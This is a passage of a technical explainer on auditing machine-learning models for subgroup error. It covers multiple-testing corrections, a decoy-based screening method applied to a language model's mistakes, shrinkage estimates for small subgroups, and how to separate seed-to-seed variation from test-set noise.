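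The simplest way to avoid overstating a subgroup's error is to split the test data, search one part for subgroups with high error, and measure their error on the other. The search does not inflate this second measurement, provided the auditor does not use the second part to adjust the subgroups' definitions. The drawback is that each part contains fewer cases.

Auditors can also correct for the number of subgroups they test. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 independent tests with no real differences would produce at least one false finding 99.4% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its position. With 10 candidate subgroups and a permitted share of false findings of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. The method finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that candidate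 and all those before it. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings at or below 10%.

Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine because it returns a short list of fairly large subgroups that people then inspect. But a short list gives little protection against false discoveries if it comes from a search over a very large number of candidates, and a false pattern can look plausible to the person inspecting it.

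### Testing error patterns against decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested a way to screen such patterns in the mistakes of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The procedure, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It divides the test examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the difference in error between the discovery examples that have the property and those that don't.

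JANUS then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy applies to as many examples as the original property but has no real connection with the mistakes, so its difference in error is due to chance. If L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

(L/K) × (decoys above the threshold) / (real properties above the threshold).

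Suppose that six of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys exceed a threshold. Because 5% of the decoys passed, we would expect about 0.5 of the 10 properties to pass by chance, which is 8% of the six that passed. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is no more than 10%. It reports a property only if the holdout set shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

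The researchers first applied JANUS to 160 questions they had written, which asked the model to find a code by looking through linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when the last stage took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, although the difference shrank from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the holdout set. It also confirmed five other patterns. Four of them combined the three-lookup condition with other conditions, so they were largely the same finding. The fifth was that the model made fewer mistakes when the necessary rows were near the ends of the tables.

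JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The table also shows how the procedure performed in simulations. To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the mistakes so that no real patterns remained. For the last column, they simulated data of the same size with one real difference of 10 points.

| Test set | Questions | Properties tested | Confirmed | Any false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false report, JANUS | Real 10-point difference confirmed by JANUS |
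|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 6 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

With so few questions, JANUS would almost always miss a real difference of 10 points. The difference had to be about 36 points in the first two setups, and 46 in the third, for JANUS to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding no confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model's mistakes were evenly spread.

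The decoys also offered no advantage over established statistics. With the same 10% limit and holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties, again confirmed none on the public benchmarks, and produced fewer false reports. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's false reports in the LongBench setup from 8.4% to 3.7%.

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine on the same results. On LongBench v2, where the model got 51% of the questions wrong overall, SliceLine found subgroups with 85% to 93% error. These subgroups were defined by combinations of properties that JANUS had not tested, so its results neither confirm nor refute them. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how much an apparent pattern can shrink. In the discovery set, questions dense in names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions, with a p-value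 of 0.008 before correction. In the holdout set, the difference was 5 points.

### Estimating error in small subgroups

Even a subgroup chosen in advance may be too small for a useful estimate. If its true error rate is r and it has n independent test cases, the standard error of the measured rate is √(r(1 − r)/n). For a true error rate of 20%, that is 2 percentage points with 400 cases and 8 points with 25. Subgroups shrink quickly when they are defined by several properties at once. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that Herlihy and colleagues used, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80 and only six were Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity had fewer than 25 patients.

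Auditors often leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide a failure. Shrinkage keeps them separate but moves each estimate towards the average across subgroups, with the largest adjustments for the smallest groups. In one version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate for subgroup g is

average + τ²/(τ² + σ_g²) × (measured error − average),

where τ² is the variance of the true errors between subgroups and σ_g² is the sampling variance of the measurement. Suppose that the average error is 10%, τ is 5 points and a subgroup has a measured error of 20%. If it has 25 cases, σ_g is about 6 points and the estimate is 14%. If it has 400 cases, σ_g is 1.5 points and the estimate is 19%.

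Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average because it discounts extreme results that are probably due to chance. But it also makes a small subgroup with truly high error look closer to normal, and that may be the subgroup the auditor most needs to find.

Herlihy and colleagues adjust each subgroup's error estimate using data from related subgroups. Their structured regression predicts a subgroup's error from its age band, sex and ethnicity, so the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 also draws on data about other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The regression also includes average clinical characteristics and a separate term for each exact combination, so a combination's error can differ from what the other terms predict. A penalty keeps all these terms near zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns the original measurements,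 and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same estimate. The researchers use cross-validation to choose a penalty in between.

To test the method, the researchers trained a logistic regression model to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated its performance on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 and tried to estimate the model's true performance on each subgroup. Structured regression and two simpler kinds of shrinkage were substantially more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 patients or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best on those small subgroups, and empirical Bayes was marginally better on larger ones.

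Structured regression also produced confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they still contained the true value about as often as they should. To narrow a standard interval by 20%, an auditor would need about 56% more test cases. The method from *Model-Based Metrics* gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

The tests found no variation between subgroups in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients whom the model failed to identify. But only patients who return count towards this rate, so the intervals were wide, and Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the sample of 5,000 patients was too small to settle whether the subgroups differed.

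### An audit of 158 groups of intensive-care patients

The intensive-care study by Adu Bonsu has many of these difficulties. It compared a random forest with logistic regression in 158 subgroups specified in advance, using 50,650 test cases. A subgroup's "gap" is the difference between the two models' AUCs, so a large gap means that one model ranks those patients by risk better than the other, but not necessarily that either model has an unusually high error there. Logistic regression had also failed the accuracy check for equally good models, so the gaps are not evidence of underspecification.

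Nine of the 158 subgroups had gaps that were statistically distinguishable from 0.05, the smallest difference of interest. Eight of the nine were either all patients with a cardiac diagnosis or a subset of them defined by age, sex, ethnicity or other illnesses. As with the table lookups, these results overlap, so they are closer to one finding than to eight.

To rank the subgroups, Adu Bonsu combined the gap with the death rate. If D is the gap divided by 0.30 and S is 1 − e^(−3m), where m is the subgroup's death rate, the index is

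V = 0.25D + 0.25S + 0.5DS.

A subgroup counted as high priority if V was reliably above 0.25 and the gap was reliably above 0.05. None of the 158 subgroups met both conditions, even before correction for multiple tests. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over came closest. Their V was 0.307, but with only 581 patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.218 to 0.397, which includes values below 0.25. For all 3,386 cardiac patients, V was 0.193, with an interval of 0.163 to 0.223.

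Most of the subgroups were too small for the audit to be informative. Adu Bonsu could calculate the required sample size for 156 of them, and 57 (36.5%) met it. Of the subgroups defined by one property, 75% were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Among the nine subgroups with distinguishable gaps, only the full cardiac group was large enough.

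Adu Bonsu also compared the ranking by V in the test data with the ranking by gap in a separate validation set. The rank correlation was 0.032, close to zero. Adu Bonsu takes this as a sign that the ranking is unstable, and small samples probably contributed. But V and the gap are also different quantities, so their rankings could differ even with unlimited data. For example, a subgroup with no gap and a death rate of 30% has a V of 0.148, slightly above the 0.141 of a subgroup with a gap of 0.06 and a death rate of 10%. Comparing the same quantity in both sets would have tested stability more clearly.

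Searching over models can inflate results, just as searching over subgroups can. When Adu Bonsu compared all 10 pairs of the five candidate models, 67 subgroups had a gap above the 0.05 floor in at least one pair, compared with nine for the original pair. Some of the increase may reflect real differences between the other models, but choosing the largest of 10 gaps would raise the number even if all five models were equally good.

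The study's simulations also show that standard formulas can fail in very small groups. With 25 patients and no true gap between the models, the procedure reported a gap 60.6% of the time. The formulas became more reliable at about 200 patients, and all nine subgroups in the main result were larger than that.

### What a high error rate says about its cause

If a subgroup's high error persists on new test cases, the auditor has good evidence that this model performs badly there, but not of why. In another experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network trained to sort pictures into broad classes such as marine mammals classified 78% of dolphins correctly. After the researchers removed three-quarters of the dolphins from the training data, a new network classified 64% correctly, while accuracy for marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. A search for high-error subgroups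 would probably flag dolphins in the second network. The shortage of examples might lower accuracy on dolphins in every training run, or it might allow what the network learns about dolphins to vary between runs. The auditor can't tell which from one network's errors.

Comparing equally accurate models in that subgroup can make the variation between them look larger than it is if the comparison includes the model used in the search. The auditor chose the subgroup because that model had high error there, so other models will tend to do better. The auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the first model out of the comparison and using new test cases.

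An auditor could also search directly for subgroups where models disagree. SliceLine accepts any non-negative number as the error for a case, so the auditor could enter the share of model pairs that give different predictions for that case. The search would then return subgroups where the models often disagree, though their error rates there would not necessarily differ.

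## Separating run-to-run variance from sampling noise

When an auditor tests equally accurate models from different training runs on the same subgroup, their measured error rates will usually differ even if the models are equally good at that subgroup, because a limited number of test cases can't measure an error rate exactly. The auditor therefore has to estimate how much of the spread between runs would remain with unlimited test data.

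### The parts of an error table

The measured error of run s in subgroup g is the sum of five parts:

error(g, s) = overall mean + subgroup effect(g) + run effect(s) + interaction(g, s) + noise(g, s).

The overall mean is the average error across all cases and runs. The subgroup effect is how far the subgroup's average error lies above or below that mean, and it is the same in every run. The run effect is how far a run's overall error lies above or below the mean, and it is the same for every subgroup. The interaction is what remains of the run's true error in the subgroup after subtracting the mean and both effects. Noise is the difference between the true error and the error on the available test cases.

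The subgroup effect is the same for every run. If the runs all belong to the equally accurate set, their run effects differ by no more than the tolerance, so any larger true difference between runs in a subgroup must come from the interaction between run and subgroup. A large interaction therefore indicates underspecification, because the pipeline returns models with nearly the same average error but with errors distributed differently across subgroups.

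The table has only one number in each cell, so it isn't enough on its own to separate the interaction from the noise. Similarly, Ginjala and colleagues crossed three seeds with three levels of audio compression but had only one run per combination, so they could not tell an interaction between seed and compression from random error. For a table of subgroups, the missing information is in the individual test cases.

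All the runs are evaluated on the same test cases, so their sampling errors are not independent. If the cases from a subgroup happen to be unusually hard, every run will have a higher measured error there, but this doesn't spread the runs apart. They spread apart because chance during training determines which borderline cases each run gets right. The usual standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), includes both sources of variation. An auditor who treats the runs' confidence intervals as independent may therefore expect too much spread from noise and dismiss a real difference between runs.

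### A worked example with three subgroups

The following figures are invented. Five runs of one pipeline, differing only in their seeds, have these error rates on 10,000 test cases:

| Subgroup | Cases | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,200 | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.2 points |
| B | 400 | 15.0% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.0% | 0.4 points |
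| C | 400 | 10% | 18% | 12% | 20% | 15% | 15.0% | 4.1 points |
| All cases | 10,000 | 10.38% | 10.45% | 10.35% | 10.42% | 10.39% | 10.40% | 0.04 points |

Overall error stays between 10.35% and 10.45%, so ordinary validation gives no reason to prefer any run. An audit of run 5 alone would find nearly the same error in B and C. But run 4 makes 40 more mistakes than run 1 in C and about 37 fewer in A, so overall error hardly changes.

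The overall mean is 10.4%, and B and C both have a subgroup effect of 4.6 points. Run 1 has a run effect of −0.02 points, so without any interaction or noise its error in C would be 14.98%. Its measured error is 10%, so the interaction and noise together account for −4.98 points. In B, they account for only 0.02 points.

To see how much of the spread in C could be noise, let q_i be the probability that a new run of the pipeline gets case i wrong. Whether a particular run makes that mistake is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance q_i(1 − q_i). If mistakes on different cases are independent within a run, their variances add up, and the variance of the subgroup's error is

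(1/n²) Σ q_i(1 − q_i), summed over its n cases.

The auditor may not know each q_i, but their average, q, is the subgroup's mean error. The average of q_i(1 − q_i) equals q minus the average of q_i². Since the average of some squares is never smaller than the square of their average, this can't exceed q − q², or q(1 − q). The standard deviation from noise is therefore at most

√(q(1 − q)/n).

For B and C, that is √(0.15 × 0.85/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The noise reaches this limit only if every case is equally likely to be wrong. If the same 60 cases are wrong in every run and the other 340 never are, the error rate doesn't vary between runs. B seems close to this, since its standard deviation is only 0.4 points. Its high average error is a stable gap, which could have several causes besides underspecification.

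The standard deviation in C is 4.1 points, more than twice the limit. The squared differences between C's five error rates and their mean add up to 68, and dividing by the maximum noise variance of 3.19 gives a ratio of 21.3. If there were only noise, even at its maximum, this ratio would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs, and would reach 21.3 or more with a probability of about 0.0003. Multiplying that probability by three, to account for testing three subgroups, still gives less than 0.001. The ratio is 0.2 for B and 1.0 for A, so neither varies more than noise would allow.

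The test is much better at detecting that C varies than at measuring how much. Subtracting the maximum noise variance from the observed variance leaves a real standard deviation of about 3.7 points. But five runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for C's observed standard deviation is about 2.5 to 11.8 points.

The limit also depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the 400 cases in C are four pictures of each of 100 patients, and every run gives the same answer for all four pictures of a patient. There are then only 100 independent cases, and the limit rises to 3.6 points. The chi-square value falls to 5.3, with a probability of about 0.25, so the spread could easily be noise. An auditor with several records per patient should calculate the noise from the number of patients, or test the runs on new patients.

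### Shuffling the labels of skin types

A permutation test can account for sampling noise without a formula. D'Amour and colleagues used one in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* to study a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained the model 10 times with different random initial weights in the layer added for fine-tuning. They then measured each trained model's accuracy on each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale (I is the lightest and VI the darkest). Accuracy within some skin types, particularly II and IV, varied more between models than overall accuracy did. But accuracy would vary more in smaller groups of images even if skin type made no difference.

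For type IV, which has 798 images, the test works as follows:

1. Calculate the accuracy of each of the 10 models on the 798 images, and then the variance of the 10 accuracies.
2. Shuffle the skin-type labels among all the test images, leaving the models' predictions attached to their images. The label "type IV" now belongs to a random set of 798 images.
3. Calculate the variance of the 10 accuracies on this random set.
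4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the variance is at least as large as the one for the real type IV.

Each image keeps its 10 results throughout, so the test automatically allows for the fact that all the models share the same images. The results were as follows:

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
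| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV varied more than a random set of the same size usually would. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory and say only that the variation for type IV "seems to be more systematic".

This is weak evidence once all four tests are counted. If skin type made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises the p-value for type IV to 0.12. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies this correction when it compares each subgroup of patients with all the others. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, set to allow 10% of findings to be false, would require the smallest of four p-values to be at most 0.025, so the result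 would not be significant by that method either. Even if we counted only types II and IV, which the researchers singled out, the Bonferroni-corrected value would be 0.06.

The other three results don't show that accuracy was stable for those skin types either. With only 109 images of type V, noise alone could produce a standard deviation of about 4 points if the error rate were 25%, so the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Testing the same 10 models on more images of types II, IV and V would help settle the question.

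A subgroup can also have a low p-value in this test because its images are harder than average. More of them may then be borderline, in which case the models' accuracy will vary more by chance. In the invented example, noise could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points in a random set of 400 cases, compared with 1.8 points in B or C, because the random set has a lower error rate.

Shuffling the results between models instead of shuffling the labels avoids this problem. For each image, the auditor keeps the number of models that got it wrong but randomly reassigns which models those were. Every image stays equally difficult, but no model can be consistently better or worse on the subgroup except by chance. D'Amour and colleagues used a similar test for the ImageNet models described earlier, comparing the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if mistakes fell randomly among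 the models. For BiT, the larger network, the p-value was 0.474 on ordinary photographs and 0.000 on ObjectNet, the collection of objects in unusual settings.

### The argument that most variation comes from the test set

The difference between those two p-values is central to the strongest objection to treating variation between runs as underspecification. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* that repeated runs of a standard pipeline produce models of almost equal quality, and that their scores differ mainly because the test set is finite.

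Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. After 64 passes over the training data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some runs were truly better. The correlation was close to zero, and the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

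Mistakes on different images were also almost independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan used the formula (1/n²) Σ q_i(1 − q_i) to predict the variance in accuracy across runs if all mistakes were independent. The predicted standard deviation was 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149.

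The small excess over the prediction gives an estimate of the real variation. With n test cases, the estimate is

n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance predicted from independent mistakes).

For CIFAR-10, this gives a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.033 points, so the variance in true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports a similar result with a much faster training method. In 10,000 runs with several settings, the variance in true accuracy was always at most one-fifth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

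Jordan also derives a way to predict the noise without training many models. It assumes that the runs are "class-wise calibrated", which means, for instance, that if 30% of runs label certain images "cat", 30% of those images are cats. For a task with two classes, the variance from noise is then about r/(2n), where r is the error rate. This formula closely matched the variation in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. If it held in subgroup C, the noise there would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of the maximum of 1.8. But calibration on the whole dataset doesn't guarantee calibration in every subgroup, so the maximum is safer for an audit.

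Part of Jordan's result is compatible with underspecification. An underspecified pipeline produces models with nearly equal held-out performance, and Jordan shows that their performance can be even closer than test scores suggest. His argument challenges claims about subgroups within the held-out data more. If mistakes on any two cases are independent, so are mistakes on two cases in the same subgroup. The subgroup's error would then vary from run to run only because it has few test cases, and an auditor who ranked the runs by that error would be ranking them by chance.

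### Whether the argument extends to subgroups

Mistakes that are almost independent across a whole test set can still make a subgroup's true error differ between runs. Jordan proves that the variance of a model's true error equals the average covariance between its mistakes on pairs of cases, and the same proof applies within a subgroup. For the standard deviation of true error in C to be 3.7 points, the average covariance there would have to be 0.037², or about 0.0014. If two cases are each wrong in 15% of runs, both would be wrong in 2.25% of runs if they were independent, and in about 2.39% with a covariance of 0.0014. Among the 50 million pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, Jordan found only five that deviated from independence by 2 percentage points or more. That check would not detect a subgroup in which every pair deviated by 0.14 points.

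The tiny variation in overall accuracy sets a tighter limit on how much the subgroup's error can vary. If errors outside the subgroup did not change, a standard deviation of 3.7 points in 4% of the data would make the overall standard deviation about 0.15 points, several times Jordan's estimate of 0.033. To match that estimate, the subgroup's standard deviation could be at most about 0.8 points. It could be larger only if errors elsewhere moved in the opposite direction, as they do in A. Jordan's experiments measure average accuracy on whole test sets, so they don't show whether such trade-offs are common.

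*The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) separates the variance of BERT's accuracy across seeds into a part from independent mistakes and a part from covariance between examples. The independent part was similar for ordinary test sets and for analysis sets, which researchers design to test specific abilities. The covariance was much higher for the analysis sets and accounted for most of their greater instability. If many sentences require the same grammatical rule, a run that hasn't learned the rule will get many of them wrong together.

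A larger test set also helps to separate sampling noise from real differences between runs, because only the noise shrinks as the number of cases grows. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the ratio of the highest to the lowest word error rate among accent groups. The confidence interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.273 to 1.219. Noise therefore can't explain most of the spread between seeds. However, most of that spread disappeared after the adjustment for overall error described earlier, so in terms of the error table it is largely a run effect on unfamiliar data.

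The evidence on women's and men's predicted incomes is harder to assess in this way. Ganesh and colleagues tested every run on the same fifth of the data, so some of the variation in the gap between women and men could be due to those test cases. Their experiment with a balanced mix of women at the end of a pass through the training data is more convincing, because a deliberate change to the training order should not move the gap in a predictable direction if the variation were only chance results on borderline test cases.

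*Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports another large difference between seeds in language models that detect toxic comments. Across seeds, one model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of the gap in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. These ranges alone don't show how much of the variation comes from differences between runs rather than sampling noise. An auditor would need the number of comments from each group, or the individual predictions, to calculate the noise.

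An auditor who has the individual predictions can apply Jordan's split to a single subgroup. If the real standard deviation in subgroup C is 3.7 points, and its cases are split into two halves of 200, the runs' errors on the two halves should have a correlation of at least about 0.7. If the spread is only noise, the correlation should be close to zero. Five runs are too few to measure a correlation well, so this check needs more runs than the chi-square test.

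### Larger differences on unfamiliar data

Jordan found two exceptions to his own argument. One was data from a different source. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and used the formula for real variance to estimate how much their true accuracy varied on five sets of images:

| Test images | Relation to the training data | Real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Same source | 0.034 points |
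| ImageNet-V2 | New images meant to match | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted | 0.257 points |

On sketches, a typical set of 50 runs would include two whose true accuracies differed by more than 1 point. Runs that did better on sketches did not tend to do better on ObjectNet, so no general quality made some runs better on all unfamiliar data. Jordan did not know why variation increases with the shift. Underspecification would produce this pattern, because the training data constrain a model's behaviour on familiar images more than on sketches.

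The other exception was unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Removing sampling noise reduces the smaller model's standard deviation on the test set from 0.80 points to about 0.21, but the larger model's only from 2.24 to 2.08. Such runs differ in ordinary held-out accuracy, though, so a developer could reject the bad ones with a validation set. Only differences among the remaining, equally accurate runs would be evidence of underspecification.

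Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used Jordan's split to study certified local robustness, which accuracy doesn't measure. An image is certified if a program can prove that no change to its pixels below a set size would alter the model's prediction. Le and Cao trained 10 networks on handwritten digits and 10 to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped each run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, so the runs were almost equally accurate. They then tried to certify 100 images for each network.

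For the digits, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for the share of certified images. With an average share of 54.3% and 100 images, sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points. The networks' results on the first 50 images also correlated at 0.966 or higher with their results on the other 50. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.311. The standard deviation was between about 5 and 6 points at most of the pixel-change sizes tested, close to what noise alone could produce, and reached 11.8 points only at the largest size. The seed therefore had a large real effect on the robustness of the digit networks, but the evidence for the Mars networks is less consistent.

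### Claims that one model is better than another

Real variation between runs also matters when researchers compare two methods and train each only once, because the more accurate model might owe its advantage to a favorable random seed rather than a better method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, published in November 2025, simulates how much this variation raises the evidence needed to show that one method is better in medical imaging. It extends an analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming that one method outperformed another.

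In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. For models A and B, the variance of the measured difference in average score is

(s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here s is the standard deviation of a model's scores across images, r is the correlation between the two models' scores, and n is the number of test images. The first term shrinks as n grows. The simulation adds the other two terms, where δ is the standard deviation between seeds. Adding test images doesn't reduce these two terms, because it doesn't change which seed the researchers happened to use.

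In the simulation, δ is 0.01, or 1 point on a scale of 100. The table shows the lead needed to reduce the chance of a false claim to 5%, calculated from the formula with the paper's estimate of s (0.197) and a typical correlation of 0.67.

| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
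| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

A 1-point lead would therefore be unconvincing no matter how many images the researchers tested. The simulation used a different statistical model for classification. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead in accuracy would leave more than a 5% chance of a false claim.

Jordan's argument suggests that these requirements are too strict for overall accuracy on large test sets. δ comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, so some of the variation between seeds was probably noise from those small test sets. The first part of the formula already includes that noise, so the formula may count it twice. According to the paper, the variation would probably be lower on larger test sets, though subgroups would probably remain more variable. With Jordan's estimate of about 0.03 points for ordinary photographs, variation between seeds would add almost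 nothing to the lead needed.

The calculation is very different for a subgroup like C. If two pipelines each have a true run-to-run standard deviation of 3.7 points there, comparing one run of each would require a lead of about 8.6 points, even with unlimited test cases. Averaging 10 runs of each would reduce the required lead to 2.7 points.

Ginjala and colleagues make a similar calculation for speech recognition. The gap between ethnic groups, as a proportion of overall error, had a standard deviation of 0.108 across seeds. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so if two systems were each trained once, their gaps would have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.108, or about 0.30, to fall outside the usual 95% range. For the ratio between accent groups, detecting a difference of 0.5 with 80% probability would take 94 seeds per system. The researchers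 estimated the variation between seeds from six runs and say the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Seed variation can also undermine comparisons of methods for making models fairer. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap between women and men still varied widely between runs, even with established methods for reducing it. They also cite a study of clinical text by Amir and colleagues, in which such methods made no statistically significant improvement after the researchers accounted for randomness in training.

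A hospital choosing between two finished models doesn't need to account for variation between random seeds, because it will use those models, not new training runs. It needs only enough test cases from each subgroup to compare the models. If the supplier later retrains the chosen model, even on the same data, the hospital will have to test it on each subgroup again.

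## Other reasons why error differs between subgroups

In the invented example with five runs, subgroup B had an average error of 15%, compared with 10% in subgroup A, and B's error hardly changed from run to run. An unlucky seed can't explain such a stable gap, so an auditor has to look for causes in the cases, the labels, the training data and the type of model. The part of a gap that remains after the auditor has measured these causes is unexplained, and its size depends on how much the auditor has checked. Rereading the labels can explain a gap that was previously unexplained, so an unexplained gap is not in itself evidence of underspecification.

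### Harder cases and noisier outcomes

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample. For squared error, the average error in subgroup g is then

noise_g + bias_g + variance_g.

Noise is the error that the best possible predictor would still make using the recorded features. Bias comes from how far the average of the trained models is from that predictor, and variance comes from how much individual models differ from their average. A similar formula holds for error rates, with the models' majority vote in place of their average.

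This variance differs from run-to-run variance because it concerns predictions for individual people, which can change from model to model while the subgroup's error rate stays the same.

When outcomes are noisier in one subgroup, even the best possible model makes more errors on that subgroup. Chen and colleagues used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people without managerial jobs, 26% of men and 9% of women earned that much. Predicting that none of them did would be wrong almost three times as often for men as for women, without any fault in the training.

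A gap due to noise appears in every run and with every type of model, and more training data doesn't remove it. The noise is hard to measure directly. One method, which checks how often people with similar records have different outcomes, gave a lowest possible error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another gave 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The two methods' ranges don't overlap for either men or women, so such estimates are at best a rough guide.

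### Label errors

Wrong labels in the test data can also produce the same gap in every run. If a share η of a subgroup's yes-or-no labels is wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a true error rate r appears as

r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = r + η(1 − 2r).

Wrong labels can make the measured error differ between subgroups. If the true error is 10% in two subgroups, but 5% of the labels are wrong in one of them, the measured error there is 14%. To check for wrong labels, experts can relabel a random sample from each subgroup without seeing the model's predictions. Relabeling only the model's apparent mistakes would miss the wrong labels that agree with the model.

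In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how sensitive an audit is to label errors by randomly flipping up to 30% of the test labels without changing the model. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The smallest group was more affected than the largest in every dataset.

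They also flipped training labels at random and retrained the models. Flipping 5% was enough to significantly change the results for the smallest groups. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group better than the smaller one. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than others, so random flips show how fragile a result is but not how much real label errors have distorted it.

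### Too few training examples

A model may fit a subgroup poorly because its training data included few examples from that subgroup. The usual check is a learning curve, which shows how the subgroup's error changes as the amount of training data increases. Chen and colleagues fit the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

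In the census data, the gap between women and men in the false negative rate fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. A model trained on 80% of the data had a false negative rate of 44.8% for women and 38.8% for men, a gap of 6 points. Extrapolating the learning curves gave an estimate of about 4 points with unlimited data. The gap in the false positive rate was 7.8 points, and the estimate for unlimited data was 8, so collecting more records of the same kind would probably not have reduced it. Estimates of δ, the error that would remain with unlimited data, are uncertain because at practical sample sizes most of the curve's shape comes from the term that shrinks as data is added.

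A subgroup's rarity in the training data does not always increase a model's error on it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. In a chest X-ray task, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. In a skin-lesion task, accuracy on images from one source fell by almost 10% when the fine-tuning data included no images from that source. Neither a subgroup's rarity nor the initial error on it consistently predicted whether increasing its share would improve accuracy on it.

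Alloula and colleagues found that a better predictor was how clearly the model's internal features separated a subgroup from other cases. Subgroups that were more clearly separated benefited more. However, all the models had already trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so even a subgroup with a 0% share in fine-tuning had appeared in their earlier training data.

### Missing features and models that are too simple

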